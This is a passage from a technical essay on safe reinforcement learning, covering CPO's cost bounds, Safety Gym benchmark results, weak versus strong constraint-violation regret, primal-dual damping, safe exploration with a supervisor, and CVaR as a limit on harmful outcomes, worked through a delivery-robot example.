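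The slack is also proportional to ε_C, which is only assumed to be 1 here. A value of 1 means that, in the worst state, taking one action from the new policy and then returning to the old one changes the expected cost by 1, the equivalent of one more unsafe step. The true value could be much lower, or much higher, since a single bad action can lead to costs at every later step. At δ = 0.01, the slack drops below the maximum cost of 100 once ε_C is below about 0.07.

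Smaller updates also tend to reduce ε_C, since it is zero when the two policies are identical. Suppose one action never changes the expected cost by more than 1, and the KL limit holds in every state. Then ε_C is at most √(δ/2), and the slack is at most γδ/(1−γ)². At δ = 0.01 this is 99, which is still useless, but δ now only has to shrink to about 0.0001 to give a slack of 1. This δ is about 20,000 times the value in the table.

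However, CPO limits the KL divergence only on average over the states that the old policy visits, while ε_C is a maximum over all states. In a state that takes up 0.1% of the old policy's time, the divergence can reach 10 without breaking an average limit of 0.01, and the new policy may then behave completely differently there. This gap matters for safety because dangerous situations are often ones the policy has rarely been in.

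When the slack is small enough for the bound to be informative, the theorem has the same consequences as any other limit on expected cost, except that the limit is d plus the slack rather than d. At the usual step sizes, its main use is to explain why a trust region helps.

### What the implementation adds

Even the trust-region update is impractical to solve exactly for a policy with thousands of parameters, so Achiam and colleagues approximate it. The theorem doesn't cover these approximations.

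CPO approximates the surrogates for return and cost as linear in the network's parameters, and the KL divergence as quadratic. The simplified problem has a Lagrange multiplier for each constraint, like λ in the previous section, and when there is only one constraint, a formula gives the solution. CPO calculates the multipliers from scratch at every update, whereas primal-dual optimization (PDO) carries them over from one update to the next and adjusts them gradually.

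CPO estimates all the quantities in the problem from sampled runs. The humanoid robot experiment used 50,000 steps of data per update, in runs of up to 1,000 steps, so the cost estimate came from as few as 50 runs. CPO also had to estimate the advantages, partly from sampled costs and partly from a second network's predictions of future cost. "Constrained Policy Optimization" reports that, for the more complex robots, relying on sampled costs all the way to the end of the run greatly overestimated how strongly the cost depended on the policy's parameters, and the algorithm then took unsafe steps. The researchers had to tune the balance between sampled and predicted costs by hand.

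Because the linear approximation may be inaccurate, a line search then shortens the proposed step until the sampled surrogate satisfies the constraint. This check uses the same data, so it can't detect errors in the surrogate. If the current policy is so far above the cost limit that the simplified problem has no solution, CPO uses that update to reduce cost without regard to reward.

The last addition is a safety margin called cost shaping. A small network learns to predict the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, and CPO adds this probability to the cost. The shaped cost is never lower than the true cost, so keeping the shaped cost within the budget keeps the true cost within it too. The shaped cost also gives the algorithm some warning before a violation, whereas the true cost stays at zero until the violation happens.

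### The 2017 experiments

Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on two kinds of simulated task. In the circle task, a robot earns reward for running around a large circle, but each step outside a strip narrower than the circle has a cost of 1. The robots were a point mass, a four-legged "ant" and a simple humanoid. In the gather task, the robot earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. Only the point mass and the ant attempted this task. TRPO, which ignored the costs, exceeded the budget in every task, so the constraints conflicted with the reward.

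CPO stayed near the cost limit throughout training in all five combinations of robot and task, and it followed the limit almost exactly in the two with the point mass. PDO, which used the same trust-region updates, usually met the constraint by the end of training but not during it. On the ant's circle task, PDO stayed roughly within the limit until about the 350th update, when the ant learned to run and the cost rose faster than the Lagrange multiplier could adjust. Starting the multiplier at a very high value of 1,000 prevented violations in the point-mass tasks but could substantially reduce the return.

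The published curves show the shaped cost, except for the point mass's gather task, which didn't use shaping. Since true costs are no higher than shaped ones, any violation would also appear in the curves. But "almost exactly at the limit" refers to the shaped cost, which already includes the safety margin. A separate comparison on the two ant tasks showed the true cost. Shaping made up for nearly all of CPO's approximation error there, though CPO nearly met the constraint without it.

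The paper also compared CPO with fixed penalties of 1, 5 and 50 per unit of shaped cost. On the ant's circle task, a penalty of 1 produced policies that maximized reward but incurred enormous costs, while a penalty of 5 kept the ant from learning to earn any reward. The delivery robot was just as sensitive to penalties around its break-even value of 100. A penalty between 1 and 5 might have worked for the ant, but the authors didn't test one.

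### Safety Gym

Two years later, Ray and two colleagues, including Achiam, ran CPO on Safety Gym, a harder and more varied set of tasks, and got a different result.

Safety Gym's 18 environments with constraints combine three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. A point robot, a two-wheeled car or a four-legged "Doggo" has to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. Forbidden areas, fragile vases, pillars and moving obstacles surround the robot, with more of them at the higher level. Their layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot can't memorize a safe path. Each step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, so a limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode allows unsafe interactions in 2.5% of steps.

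The study compared CPO with Lagrangian methods, the family that includes PDO. These were built on TRPO and on a newer algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The table gives average results at the end of training, over three runs per environment. All figures are relative to PPO without constraints, and the overrun is the amount by which the average cost exceeds the budget.

| Algorithm | Return, all 18 | Overrun, all 18 | Return, Doggo | Overrun, Doggo |
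|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no constraint) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO (no constraint) | 1.09 | 1.13 | 0.69 | 1.51 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 1.07 |

CPO exceeded the constraint limit by roughly half as much as TRPO, the algorithm it builds on, but it still failed to meet the constraint in nearly every environment. The Lagrangian methods came close to meeting it. Over all of training, CPO's rate of unsafe steps was 65% of PPO's, compared with about 25% for the Lagrangian methods. With the Doggo robot, CPO exceeded the limit by more than PPO, which had no constraint.

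CPO also earned two to three times as much return as the Lagrangian methods, but Ray and colleagues rank any policy that meets the constraint above any policy that doesn't. I think that's the right rule if the budget really is a safety limit. Still, the Lagrangian results with Doggo are not much of a success, because the robots stayed within budget but earned almost nothing. Ray and colleagues describe safe walking as unsolved by any of the constrained algorithms they tried.

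These results aren't fully comparable with those from 2017. Ray and colleagues left out cost shaping, which had provided a safety margin that covered most of CPO's error in the ant tasks. They also tuned each type of algorithm by hand and warned that the results might not reflect the best performance of any of them. But CPO without shaping had nearly met its constraints in 2017, so the missing safety margin alone probably doesn't explain the failure. Ray and colleagues attributed it to approximation error and concluded that the new environments were harder.

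Achiam's 2021 doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, was more specific. The results indicated that CPO had kept the surrogate within its limit, so the overrun probably came from the gap between the surrogate and the true cost, which Proposition 2 bounds. With a slack like the 1,400 calculated above, even a very large overrun would be consistent with the theorem.

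The Lagrangian methods have plausibly done better because they respond to measured cost. While the cost exceeds its limit, for whatever reason, the penalty multiplier keeps rising. CPO also measures the current cost, but it sets a new multiplier at each update based on a prediction, so if its predictions are consistently too optimistic, no correction accumulates.

Achiam later worked on a Lagrangian method that keeps this feedback but reacts faster and reduces the oscillation that gradual changes in the penalty weight can cause. The weight depends on the current overrun, accumulated past overruns, and how quickly the constraint cost is changing. The thesis also cautions that Safety Gym's hazards are crude versions of those in robotics, and that doing well on the benchmark doesn't show that a system is safe to deploy.

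### Later algorithms and comparisons

Several later algorithms keep the trust region but change how they enforce the constraint. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) first takes a step that improves return without regard to cost, then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the budget. If the current policy is within budget, the bound on the violation is the same as CPO's, so the numbers in the slack table still apply.

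Their theorem also covers a policy that already violates the constraint by some amount b. In the formula for the slack, δ becomes δ + αb², where α is larger when the cost is less sensitive to the policy's parameters. If αb² is three times δ, for example, the slack doubles. Across four control tasks, Yang and colleagues report less than a third as much constraint violation as earlier methods and about 15% more reward. Their guarantee is no tighter than CPO's, so it can't explain the improvement.

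Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute CPO's poor results to its simplified version of the update problem. Their method first calculates target action probabilities for each state, subject to the cost budget and a KL limit, without requiring that a particular network be able to represent them. This problem is convex, so it needs no linear approximation. The method then trains the network to match these probabilities, again within a trust region, which gives it its own worst-case violation bound.

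Researchers still use CPO as a baseline, and a recent comparison is kinder to it than Safety Gym was. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026), in *BCPPO*, trained seven algorithms on three navigation tasks from Safety Gym's successor and two walking tasks, with five training runs each. They replaced the usual costs with a small charge for large actions plus an occasional spike. CPO had a lower average cost than PPO-Lagrangian on two tasks and a higher one on three:

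| Task | CPO: cost per step | PPO-Lagrangian: cost per step | CPO: return | PPO-Lagrangian: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1.12 | 1.46 | 25.1 | 18.8 |
| Button | 1.05 | 1.00 | 20.4 | 14.8 |
| Push | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Hopper | 0.013 | 0.089 | 2,341 | 3,498 |
| Ant | 0.65 | 0.48 | 4,574 | 3,943 |

Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between training runs. On the goal task, for instance, CPO's cost had a standard deviation of 0.87. Hou and colleagues also didn't retune the algorithms for the new costs, so the table is weak evidence about which of the two is better in general. Their own method had a lower average cost than both on all five tasks, but it has no safety guarantee.

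## Constraint violations while the agent is still learning

CPO's per-update bound covers every policy the agent plays during training, not just the final one, but at ordinary settings it is too loose to exclude any level of violation. A robot that keeps learning throughout its use never has a final policy, so it needs a better guarantee. Another approach is to add up the violations over all episodes and prove that the total, known as violation regret, grows slowly.

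### Weak and strong violation

Suppose the agent plays policies π₁, …, π_K in K episodes, with a budget of d for the expected cost of each. There are two ways to total the violations:

weak violation = Σₖ (C(πₖ) − d)

strong violation = Σₖ max(0, C(πₖ) − d)

In the weak total, episodes under budget offset those over budget, while the strong total counts only the overruns. An agent that alternates between costs of 0 and 2d has zero weak violation after every second episode, although it exceeds the budget d half the time.

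The delivery robot, with its budget of 0.005, does this if it alternates between the long route and the short one. After 1,000 trips, its weak violation is 0 and its strong violation is 2.5. Returns cancel in the same way. The best policy within budget earns 99.5 on average, and the robot earns 99 on one trip and 100 on the next, so its average shortfall is also zero. Both weak measures are therefore the same as if the robot had followed the best policy from the start.

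Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, object that driving too cautiously in one episode doesn't make up for crashing in another. This objection is weaker when the total harm is the sum of the harms in each episode. The expected total cost of K episodes is Kd plus the weak violation, so the alternating robot hits five people per 1,000 trips on average, the same as the constrained optimum.

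The strong measure matters when each episode needs its own protection. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, give the example of automated anesthesia, where a few severe breaches may do irreversible harm. Extra caution with the next patient does not help a patient who faced twice the permitted risk. Cancellation can also hide long dangerous periods, since a robot that stays within its safety limit for one year and exceeds it the next can have the same weak violation as one that alternates daily.

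A bound on strong violation limits how many episodes can exceed the budget by a given amount. If the total violation is V, at most V/ε episodes can exceed the budget by ε or more. So if V grows more slowly than the number of episodes K, the share of such episodes shrinks to zero.

### Why the last policy can be unsafe

The weak violation divided by K is the amount by which a mixture of all the policies exceeds the budget, where the mixture picks one policy at random before each episode. If this amount is small, the mixture is nearly safe. The 2026 sample-size results of Liu, Li and Yang use the weak violation, and the algorithm in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* outputs a mixture. Neither result implies that the last policy is safe, but designers usually want to deploy a single policy.

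The last policy can be unsafe because of the oscillation that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues described in primal-dual methods. To see how it arises, let q be the probability that the robot takes the short route. Its return minus the priced overrun is

99 + q − λ(0.01q − 0.005).

The robot raises q whenever λ is below 100, and the algorithm raises λ whenever q is above 0.5. Suppose q is 0.5 and λ is below 100. Then q rises, and so does λ. When λ reaches 100, q stops rising, but it is still above 0.5, so λ keeps increasing. q then falls, but by the time it returns to 0.5, λ is above 100, so q keeps falling.

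Each variable's update depends only on the other's error, not its own, so the updates don't bring the pair closer to the solution. With very small steps of equal size, the point (q, λ) circles (0.5, 100) at a constant distance, and larger steps move it outward. The average over a full circle equals the solution, but the robot may never settle on the right policy.

### Damping the oscillation

Müller and colleagues use a fix that Ding and colleagues had proposed in 2023 for problems with one constraint. It adds a small term to the priced objective:

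J(π) − λ(C(π) − d) + τ(H(π) + λ²/2).

Here H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are, and τ sets the strength of the damping. The policy maximizes this expression and λ minimizes it, so the new term discourages both abrupt commitment to one action and high prices. With a step size of η, the price update becomes

λₖ₊₁ = (1 − ητ)λₖ + η(C(πₖ) − d),

which the algorithm then clips to a fixed range. The factor (1 − ητ) shrinks λ a little at every step, so λ now responds to its own size. The damped problem has a single solution, and the policy and price approach it steadily until they are within an error that depends on the step size.

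However, the damped problem has a slightly different solution from the original, one where the cost exceeds the budget by τλ. With τ = 0.00001 and λ near 100, the robot's expected cost would be 0.006 instead of 0.005, and it would take the short route on about 60% of trips. A smaller τ reduces this bias but also weakens the damping. Even when the algorithm calculates costs and returns exactly, the theorem of Müller and colleagues guarantees that the policy's return and costs are within ε of their targets only after a number of updates proportional to 1/ε¹⁰.

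An agent in an unknown environment must estimate costs and returns while it learns. Müller and colleagues use optimistic estimates, which assign higher rewards and lower costs to actions the agent has rarely tried, so that it explores them. Their analysis assumes finitely many states and actions, and at least one policy strictly within budget. With high probability, the strong violation and the strong regret in return (the total shortfall, with no credit for episodes that beat the constrained optimum) then both grow no faster than about K^0.93 over K episodes.

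This was the first such bound for an efficient primal-dual method, but the rate is slow. The exact exponent is 13/14, so the bound on the average violation shrinks as K^(−1/14), and halving it takes 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, times as many episodes. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta had already achieved a rate of √K in 2020, but their method solves linear programs over visit frequencies, which is too slow for large problems.

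Müller and colleagues tested their algorithm on small random problems with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, where the reward conflicted with the constraint. The undamped algorithm kept oscillating across the limit, while the damped one settled. The undamped algorithm looked better by the weak measure. Changing its learning rate changed the speed of the oscillations but not their size.

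The results are good evidence that damping works, but they don't test the K^0.93 rate, because the researchers chose the damping and step size by experiment. The theorem's values would have taken many episodes to show any benefit.

*Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) has since improved the analysis. For problems small enough to list every state, the number of episodes needed to bring the last policy within ε falls from about 1/ε¹⁴ to about 1/ε⁶, so halving the error takes 64 times as many episodes instead of about 16,000. The paper also extends the guarantee to large state spaces, provided functions of a suitable form can represent the policy and its values closely enough.

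### Making every violation count

In *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) reach the √K rate with an efficient algorithm and no damping. Their Lagrange multiplier is zero when the current policy is estimated to satisfy the constraint and (H + 1)/ρ otherwise. Here H is the number of steps per episode, and ρ is the slack, the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the constraint.

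The penalty is large enough that no policy gains by exceeding the budget. Apart from estimation errors, no episode's penalized return can therefore exceed the constrained optimum. No episode can then offset another's shortfall, so an ordinary bound on the total shortfall is also a strong one. Because the penalty is slightly larger than necessary, each overrun also adds to the shortfall, so the same bound limits the strong violation.

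Stradi and colleagues assume a finite problem and require the slack ρ as an input. Their bound is also large. With five states, five actions and five steps per episode, it is about 7,000√K over K episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The violation can never exceed 5K, so the bound is uninformative until K reaches about two million.

The rate also does not guarantee that the last policy is safe, but unlike a weak bound, it implies that a policy drawn at random from a long enough run will probably be close to the budget.

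### Known safe policies and safety margins

An agent that must satisfy the constraint from the first episode needs some prior knowledge. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) assume that the agent knows one policy whose expected cost c⁰ is strictly below the budget. The agent repeats this policy until it has enough data to confirm that small departures from it are also safe. It then estimates costs pessimistically, adding a margin for uncertainty, and considers only policies whose pessimistic cost is within budget. Among these, it picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of return.

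With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the agent plays is within budget. The total shortfall in return still grows as √K, multiplied by 1/(d − c⁰), so it is larger when the safe policy is only slightly under budget.

The delivery robot could start with the long route. Under the paper's confidence formula with δ = 0.05, it would need more than ten million trips on that route before it could try the short one. It could then take the short route on about one trip in 4,000, and more often as its estimate of the collision risk improved. Much of this delay arises because the formula isn't designed for rare events. A single 95% confidence test needs only about 1,200 trips without a collision to put the collision probability below 0.0025, although a guarantee that covers every episode at once would need more.

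When the agent knows how much slack exists but not which policy achieves it, Liu, Zhou and colleagues tighten the budget by a margin that shrinks roughly as 1/√k, where k is the episode number. They prove that the total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts. But this bounds only weak violation, because they sum over episodes before discarding negative totals. The algorithm exceeds the budget in early episodes and offsets this by staying under it later.

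Zuo and colleagues combine a shrinking margin with damping to get a similar result for strong violation. In each episode, the violation is at most the learning error plus the damping bias, minus the margin, or zero if that is negative. They shrink the margin slowly enough that it eventually covers both in every episode. Strong violation then grows at most logarithmically, while strong regret, measured on return, grows as K^(5/6).

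| Algorithm | Strong violation after K episodes | Increase in K that halves the average violation | Guarantee for the last policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | K^0.93 | about 16,000 times | yes |
| Stradi and colleagues | √K | 4 times | no |
| Zuo and colleagues | nearly constant | about 2 times | yes |

The constant can be very large because the proof allows violations of any size during an initial phase whose length grows with at least the ninth power of the number of steps per episode. For five steps, that factor alone is about two million.

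In their experiments, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theoretical margin by 0.00001 because it was too cautious. The proof does not cover a margin that small. On random problems with 20 states, the algorithm still kept violations near zero, while two alternatives oscillated. When the budget was fixed, the algorithm had slightly more regret in return than the better of the two alternatives.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs* proves that every algorithm needs extra data to guarantee strict feasibility. Even with a simulator that can sample the result of any action in any state, the number of samples must rise by a factor of about 1/((1−γ)ζ)², where ζ is the slack. If costs can't be negative and the budget is 0.005, the slack is at most 0.005, so with γ = 0.99 the factor is at least 400 million.

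### Long stretches of unsafe behavior

A total also doesn't show how violations cluster within an episode. Ten separate unsafe steps add as much to the total as ten in a row, although a long stay in a dangerous area may do more damage. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, therefore measure the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps as a share of the episode's length. For each third of training, they take the highest value in each batch of episodes and average the largest of these values.

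In one task, an agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the center of a circle, but each step inside the circle has a cost of 1. On the hardest version, CPO and the algorithm WCSAC were both unsafe on 11% of training steps. WCSAC limits the average cost of the worst half of outcomes rather than the overall average. In the last third of training, CPO's longest unsafe stretches took up 20% of an episode, compared with 50% for WCSAC. CPO's batches contained ten episodes, while WCSAC's contained one. This should have raised CPO's figure, so the real difference may be larger.

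The ranking reversed after training. CPO's final policies had an average cost of 8.28 against a limit of 5, while WCSAC's cost was 0.01. An algorithm can therefore explore dangerously and still end with a safe policy.

The measure can also make an unsafe policy look good. A Lagrangian version of TRPO had the shortest unsafe stretches late in training, at 19% of an episode, because it had converged to a policy that cut straight through the forbidden area, with a final cost of 9. Eckel and colleagues recommend reading the measure alongside the cost curve. Their figures are averages of only three training runs.

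### Irreversible harm and help from a mentor

A fatal episode of H steps adds at most H to the violation total, which is negligible in a bound that grows as √K. Even a guarantee of zero strong violation may be too weak if a single failure is irreparable. A robot whose collision probability exactly meets its budget of 0.005 on each of 1,000 trips has a 0.7% chance of completing them all without a collision.

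If each episode can contain at most one catastrophe, with a cost of 1, then the probability of any catastrophe in K episodes is at most Kd plus the strong violation. This bound is informative only if it is below 1, so the budget d must be smaller than 1/K. The slack is then also tiny, which makes the methods that depend on it very slow.

The underlying problem is that agents learn by trial and error. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) points out that most online learning algorithms essentially try every behavior to see what works, which is reasonable only if no mistake is too serious. Müller and colleagues likewise note that without further assumptions an agent can't know that an action is unsafe until it has tried it. The 2024 paper argues that high-stakes systems should have a designated supervisor the agent can ask for help. The agent can then learn from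 the supervisor's choices that an action is dangerous without anyone taking it.

In delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can hand any step over to an advisor, and it can end up much safer than the advisor would be alone. Suppose a disaster may happen at any step until someone enters and confirms the right n-bit code, and confirming a wrong code is fatal. The advisor can recognize the right code but could only find it by guessing, which would take about 2ⁿ steps, and disaster would almost certainly happen first. The agent has a short list of candidate codes but can't safely test them alone, so it can enter each candidate and let the advisor decide whether to confirm it.

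In one version of this example, the chance of disaster per step is proportional to 1/n⁵. As n grows, the probability of disaster approaches 1 for the advisor alone but falls at least as fast as n^(−1/4) for the agent with help. This bound shrinks slowly and is still 0.1 at n = 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

The proof assumes that the true environment is on the agent's list, that the advisor almost never makes a fatal choice, and that the advisor takes the right action with at least some fixed probability. The result is itself a bound on expected return. It limits catastrophe because a catastrophe ends all future reward, so the loss L in the earlier formula (ε + G)/L is nearly as large as the whole return.

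## What a limit on conditional value at risk rules out

The guarantees discussed so far limit average cost. Rockafellar (2007), in *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a constraint on a building's safety and asks "who would be satisfied with it only being fulfilled on the average?" Averages suit long-run operations in which good and bad outcomes can safely offset each other. For other cases, a designer can limit conditional value at risk (CVaR).

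### The average of the worst outcomes

Let Z be the cost of a run. Its value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest threshold that Z exceeds with probability at most α. Its conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average of Z over the worst fraction α of runs. At α = 1 CVaR is the mean, and as α approaches zero it approaches the highest possible cost, so a smaller α means more caution. Many papers define the level as the share of outcomes left out, so their 0.95 corresponds to α = 0.05 here.

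Suppose the delivery robot always takes the short route, where it hits someone with probability 0.01, and each collision has a cost of 1. The worst 5% of trips consist of the 1% with a collision and another 4% without one. VaR at 0.05 is 0, because only 1% of trips have a cost above 0, and CVaR is 0.01/0.05 = 0.2.

All the collision-free trips have the same cost, so the calculation must include only some of them in the worst 5%. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, warn that the simpler definitions give wrong values in such cases. For the robot, averaging every cost at or above VaR gives 0.01, and averaging only those above VaR gives 1.

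Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, found a formula that gives CVaR without first finding VaR:

CVaR_α(Z) = min over w of { w + E[max(Z − w, 0)]/α }.

Raising w slightly increases the first term by the same amount and lowers the second by P(Z > w)/α times that amount. The expression therefore falls while more than a fraction α of outcomes exceed w, and it stops falling at VaR. There, the second term is the average excess over VaR among the worst fraction α of outcomes, so the total is the average of those outcomes. For the robot, the expression equals 0.2 at w = 0 and 0.6 at w = 0.5.

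The formula also makes CVaR easier to optimize than VaR. An optimizer can replace the expectation with an average over sampled outcomes and search for w and the best decision together, whereas VaR calculated from samples can have many local minima. The original proof assumed a continuous cost distribution. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 2002) extended the approach to distributions with jumps, like the robot's.

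CVaR is also a coherent measure of risk, which *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) defines by four properties. Adding a fixed cost to every outcome raises the risk by that amount, and doubling every cost doubles the risk. A cost that is never lower than another is at least as risky. The risk of two costs combined is at most the sum of their separate risks. VaR lacks this last property. Suppose two robots each have an independent 4% chance of a collision, counting each collision as a cost of 1. At α = 0.05, each robot has a VaR of 0, but the chance of at least one collision is 7.8%, so the VaR of the total is 1. The CVaR is 0.8 for each robot and about 1.03 for the total. Limiting the CVaR of each source of harm therefore also limits the CVaR of the total to at most the sum of those limits.

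An older measure is exponential utility, (1/β) ln E[exp(βZ)], which gives large costs much more weight than small ones. Howard and Matheson applied it to Markov decision processes in 1972. The designer chooses β > 0, and a larger β means more caution. The measure isn't coherent, because doubling every cost more than doubles it. Entropic value at risk repairs this by setting β from α. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, define it for rewards, and the version for costs is

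EVaR_α(Z) = min over β > 0 of (1/β) ln(E[exp(βZ)]/α).

Like CVaR, it ranges from the mean at α = 1 to the highest possible cost as α approaches zero. It is never below CVaR at the same level and can be far above it. For the robot on the short route at α = 0.05, it is about 0.77, while CVaR is 0.2.

### Applying CVaR to the return

A designer can train the agent to maximize the CVaR of its return, which is the average return over its lowest-return runs, or can limit the CVaR of a separate cost. These approaches have very different consequences for safety.

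If the robot's reward ignores collisions, every trip on the short route returns 100 and every trip on the long route returns 99. The averages over the worst 5% of trips are therefore also 100 and 99, and a robot that maximizes CVaR takes the short route for any choice of α.

If each collision reduces the return by 50, the worst 5% of trips on the short route are the 1% that end in a collision and return 50, plus another 4% that return 100. Their average is 90, while the long route still returns 99, so the robot takes the long route. Maximizing expected return led it to take the short route, because that route's expected return is 99.5.

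In this example, CVaR at α = 0.05 gives collisions 20 times their usual weight, so the penalty at which the two routes are equally good falls from 100 to 5. This helps when the penalty for a harm is too low, but it may not be enough when the penalty is far too low. With the same weighting, even the strictest of the driving rewards that Knox and colleagues scored would still permit about 100 times a drunk teenager's crash rate, down from 2,000 times.

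Near-optimality limits how likely a policy is to cause harm, and CVaR also makes that limit tighter. Suppose a policy's CVaR of return is within ε of the best, and the policy causes harm in a run with probability p. Let B′ be the highest CVaR of any harmless policy, and let G′ be the most by which a single run's return, before penalties, can exceed B′. Suppose also that the penalty L for harm is larger than ε + G′.

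If p were α or more, harmful runs alone could fill a fraction α of all runs. The CVaR would then be at most B′ + G′ − L, which is below B′ − ε, so the policy would not be near-optimal. Hence p is below α. Now take any fraction α of runs that includes all the harmful ones. Its average return is at most B′ + G′ − Lp/α, and the worst fraction α can't do better. Near-optimality requires at least B′ − ε, so

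p ≤ α(ε + G′)/L.

With ε = 0.5, G′ = 1 and L = 200, the limit is 0.000375, compared with 0.0075 for a bound on expected return. The robot itself could hit someone on at most about one trip in 8,000, instead of one in 200. So a guarantee on the CVaR of return excludes harmful behavior that an expected-return bound permits, as long as the reward penalizes the harm. The improvement is smaller in tasks where returns vary a lot for harmless reasons, because G′ compares the best single run with a harmless policy's worst runs.

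That dependence on harmless variation is one form of a broader problem. Ray and colleagues argue in their Safety Gym paper that a risk measure on return conflates the requirements of the task with those of safety. They consider it inadequate for the same reason as a fixed penalty, whose right size nobody knows in advance.

The robot example shows how the two can be confused. Suppose traffic delays the robot on 5% of its trips along the long route, cutting the return on those trips to 80 without harming anyone. The long route's CVaR falls to 80, so with a 50-point collision penalty the robot goes back to the short route, whose CVaR is 90. The penalty now has to exceed 100, instead of 5, to keep the robot on the long route, although the danger to pedestrians hasn't changed.

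This is arguably still an improvement on expected return, which would require a penalty above 195 in the same traffic. Once the reward penalizes a harm, a risk measure makes the robot's choice depend less on whether the penalty is high enough. This helps when the designer has set the penalty roughly right, but the designer still has to set a penalty for each harm.

Rockafellar argues instead that risk should be treated the same way in objectives and constraints, because it is often somewhat arbitrary which quantity is optimized and which is limited. This argument supports applying risk measures to return as well as cost, but not merging the two into one number. Ray and colleagues themselves include limits on the CVaR of a separate cost among the constrained methods they favor.

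### Applying CVaR to a separate cost

With a separate cost, the training problem is to maximize J(π) subject to CVaR_α(cost) ≤ d. If costs are never negative, this limits the probability of any cost x above d. Suppose a fraction α or more of runs cost at least x. CVaR would then be at least x, which breaks the limit. Runs that cost at least x must therefore be rarer than α, so all of them belong to the worst fraction α, and they contribute at least x · P(cost ≥ x)/α to its average. Hence

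P(cost ≥ x) ≤ αd/x.

For an expected-cost budget of d, Markov's inequality gave a bound of d/x on the probability that a run costs x or more. With d = 5 and α = 0.05, at most 0.5% of runs can cost 50 or more under the CVaR limit, compared with 10% under the limit on the mean.

But this comparison overstates CVaR's advantage, because a budget of d is stricter when it applies to the average cost of the worst 5% of runs than when it applies to the average cost of all runs. An expected-cost budget of αd, or 0.25, gives the same bound αd/x. It also keeps CVaR within d, because the mean of a non-negative cost is at least α times its CVaR. The benefit of the CVaR limit is more room for routine costs. A policy that costs 4 on every run satisfies a CVaR limit of 5 but far exceeds a mean budget of 0.25.

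A CVaR limit adds something to an expected-cost limit only when the severity of harm varies. If the only harm is a catastrophe with cost 1 and probability p ≤ α, CVaR is p/α. For any budget d below 1, the limit CVaR ≤ d is then the same as p ≤ αd, which is an expected-cost limit with budget αd. The robot's expected-cost budget of 0.005 is equivalent to a CVaR budget of 0.1 at α = 0.05, and under either budget it takes the short route on half its trips.

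Suppose a scrape costs 1 and a death costs 1,000:

| Policy | Mean cost | VaR at 0.05 | CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scrape on every trip | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A death on 1 trip in 20,000 | 0.05 | 0 | 1 |
| A death on 1 trip in 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 20 |
| A death on 1 trip in 25 | 40 | 0 | 800 |

A mean budget of 1 permits the first three policies, while a CVaR budget of 1 permits only the first two. The CVaR budget allows as many scrapes as the mean budget but makes deaths at least 20 times rarer. It still permits some deaths because CVaR averages over the worst 5% of trips, where one very bad trip can count the same as many mildly bad ones.

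A VaR budget of 1 permits all four policies. VaR at 0.05 does not reflect an event with a 1% probability, however severe. Sarykalin and colleagues point out that the largest losses can grow without changing VaR. A limit on VaR is equivalent to a limit on the probability of exceeding a threshold, and Rockafellar objects that such limits don't distinguish an inconvenience from a disaster. Sarykalin and colleagues also see an advantage in this insensitivity, because estimates of VaR are more stable than estimates of CVaR, and decisions based on VaR may be better if the model of the extreme outcomes is poor.

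A riskier option can have a lower mean cost. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) uses a maze with two paths to a goal. The short path earns more reward and has a lower average cost, but it carries a small risk of a cost far above the safety limit. The long path has a fixed cost within the limit. An agent that considered only average cost took the short path. WCSAC, which limits CVaR, avoided the short path but got stuck and didn't take the long one either. McCarthy and colleagues think it had overestimated the long path's cost and explored too little to correct the estimate.

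### Mean and tail in a benchmark

In principle, a policy within a mean budget of d can have a CVaR as high as d/α, which is 20 times the budget at α = 0.05. In their 2026 comparison of algorithms, Hou and colleagues found that 18 of the 175 final policies met the mean budget but had a CVaR above it. As a share of only the policies that met the mean budget, the figure is higher, because some of the 175 exceeded it.

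For example, PPO-Lagrangian's policies for pushing a box had an average cost of 0.44 per step, well within the budget of 0.65, but an average CVaR of 1.33, about twice the budget. Most combinations of algorithm and task did not show this pattern.

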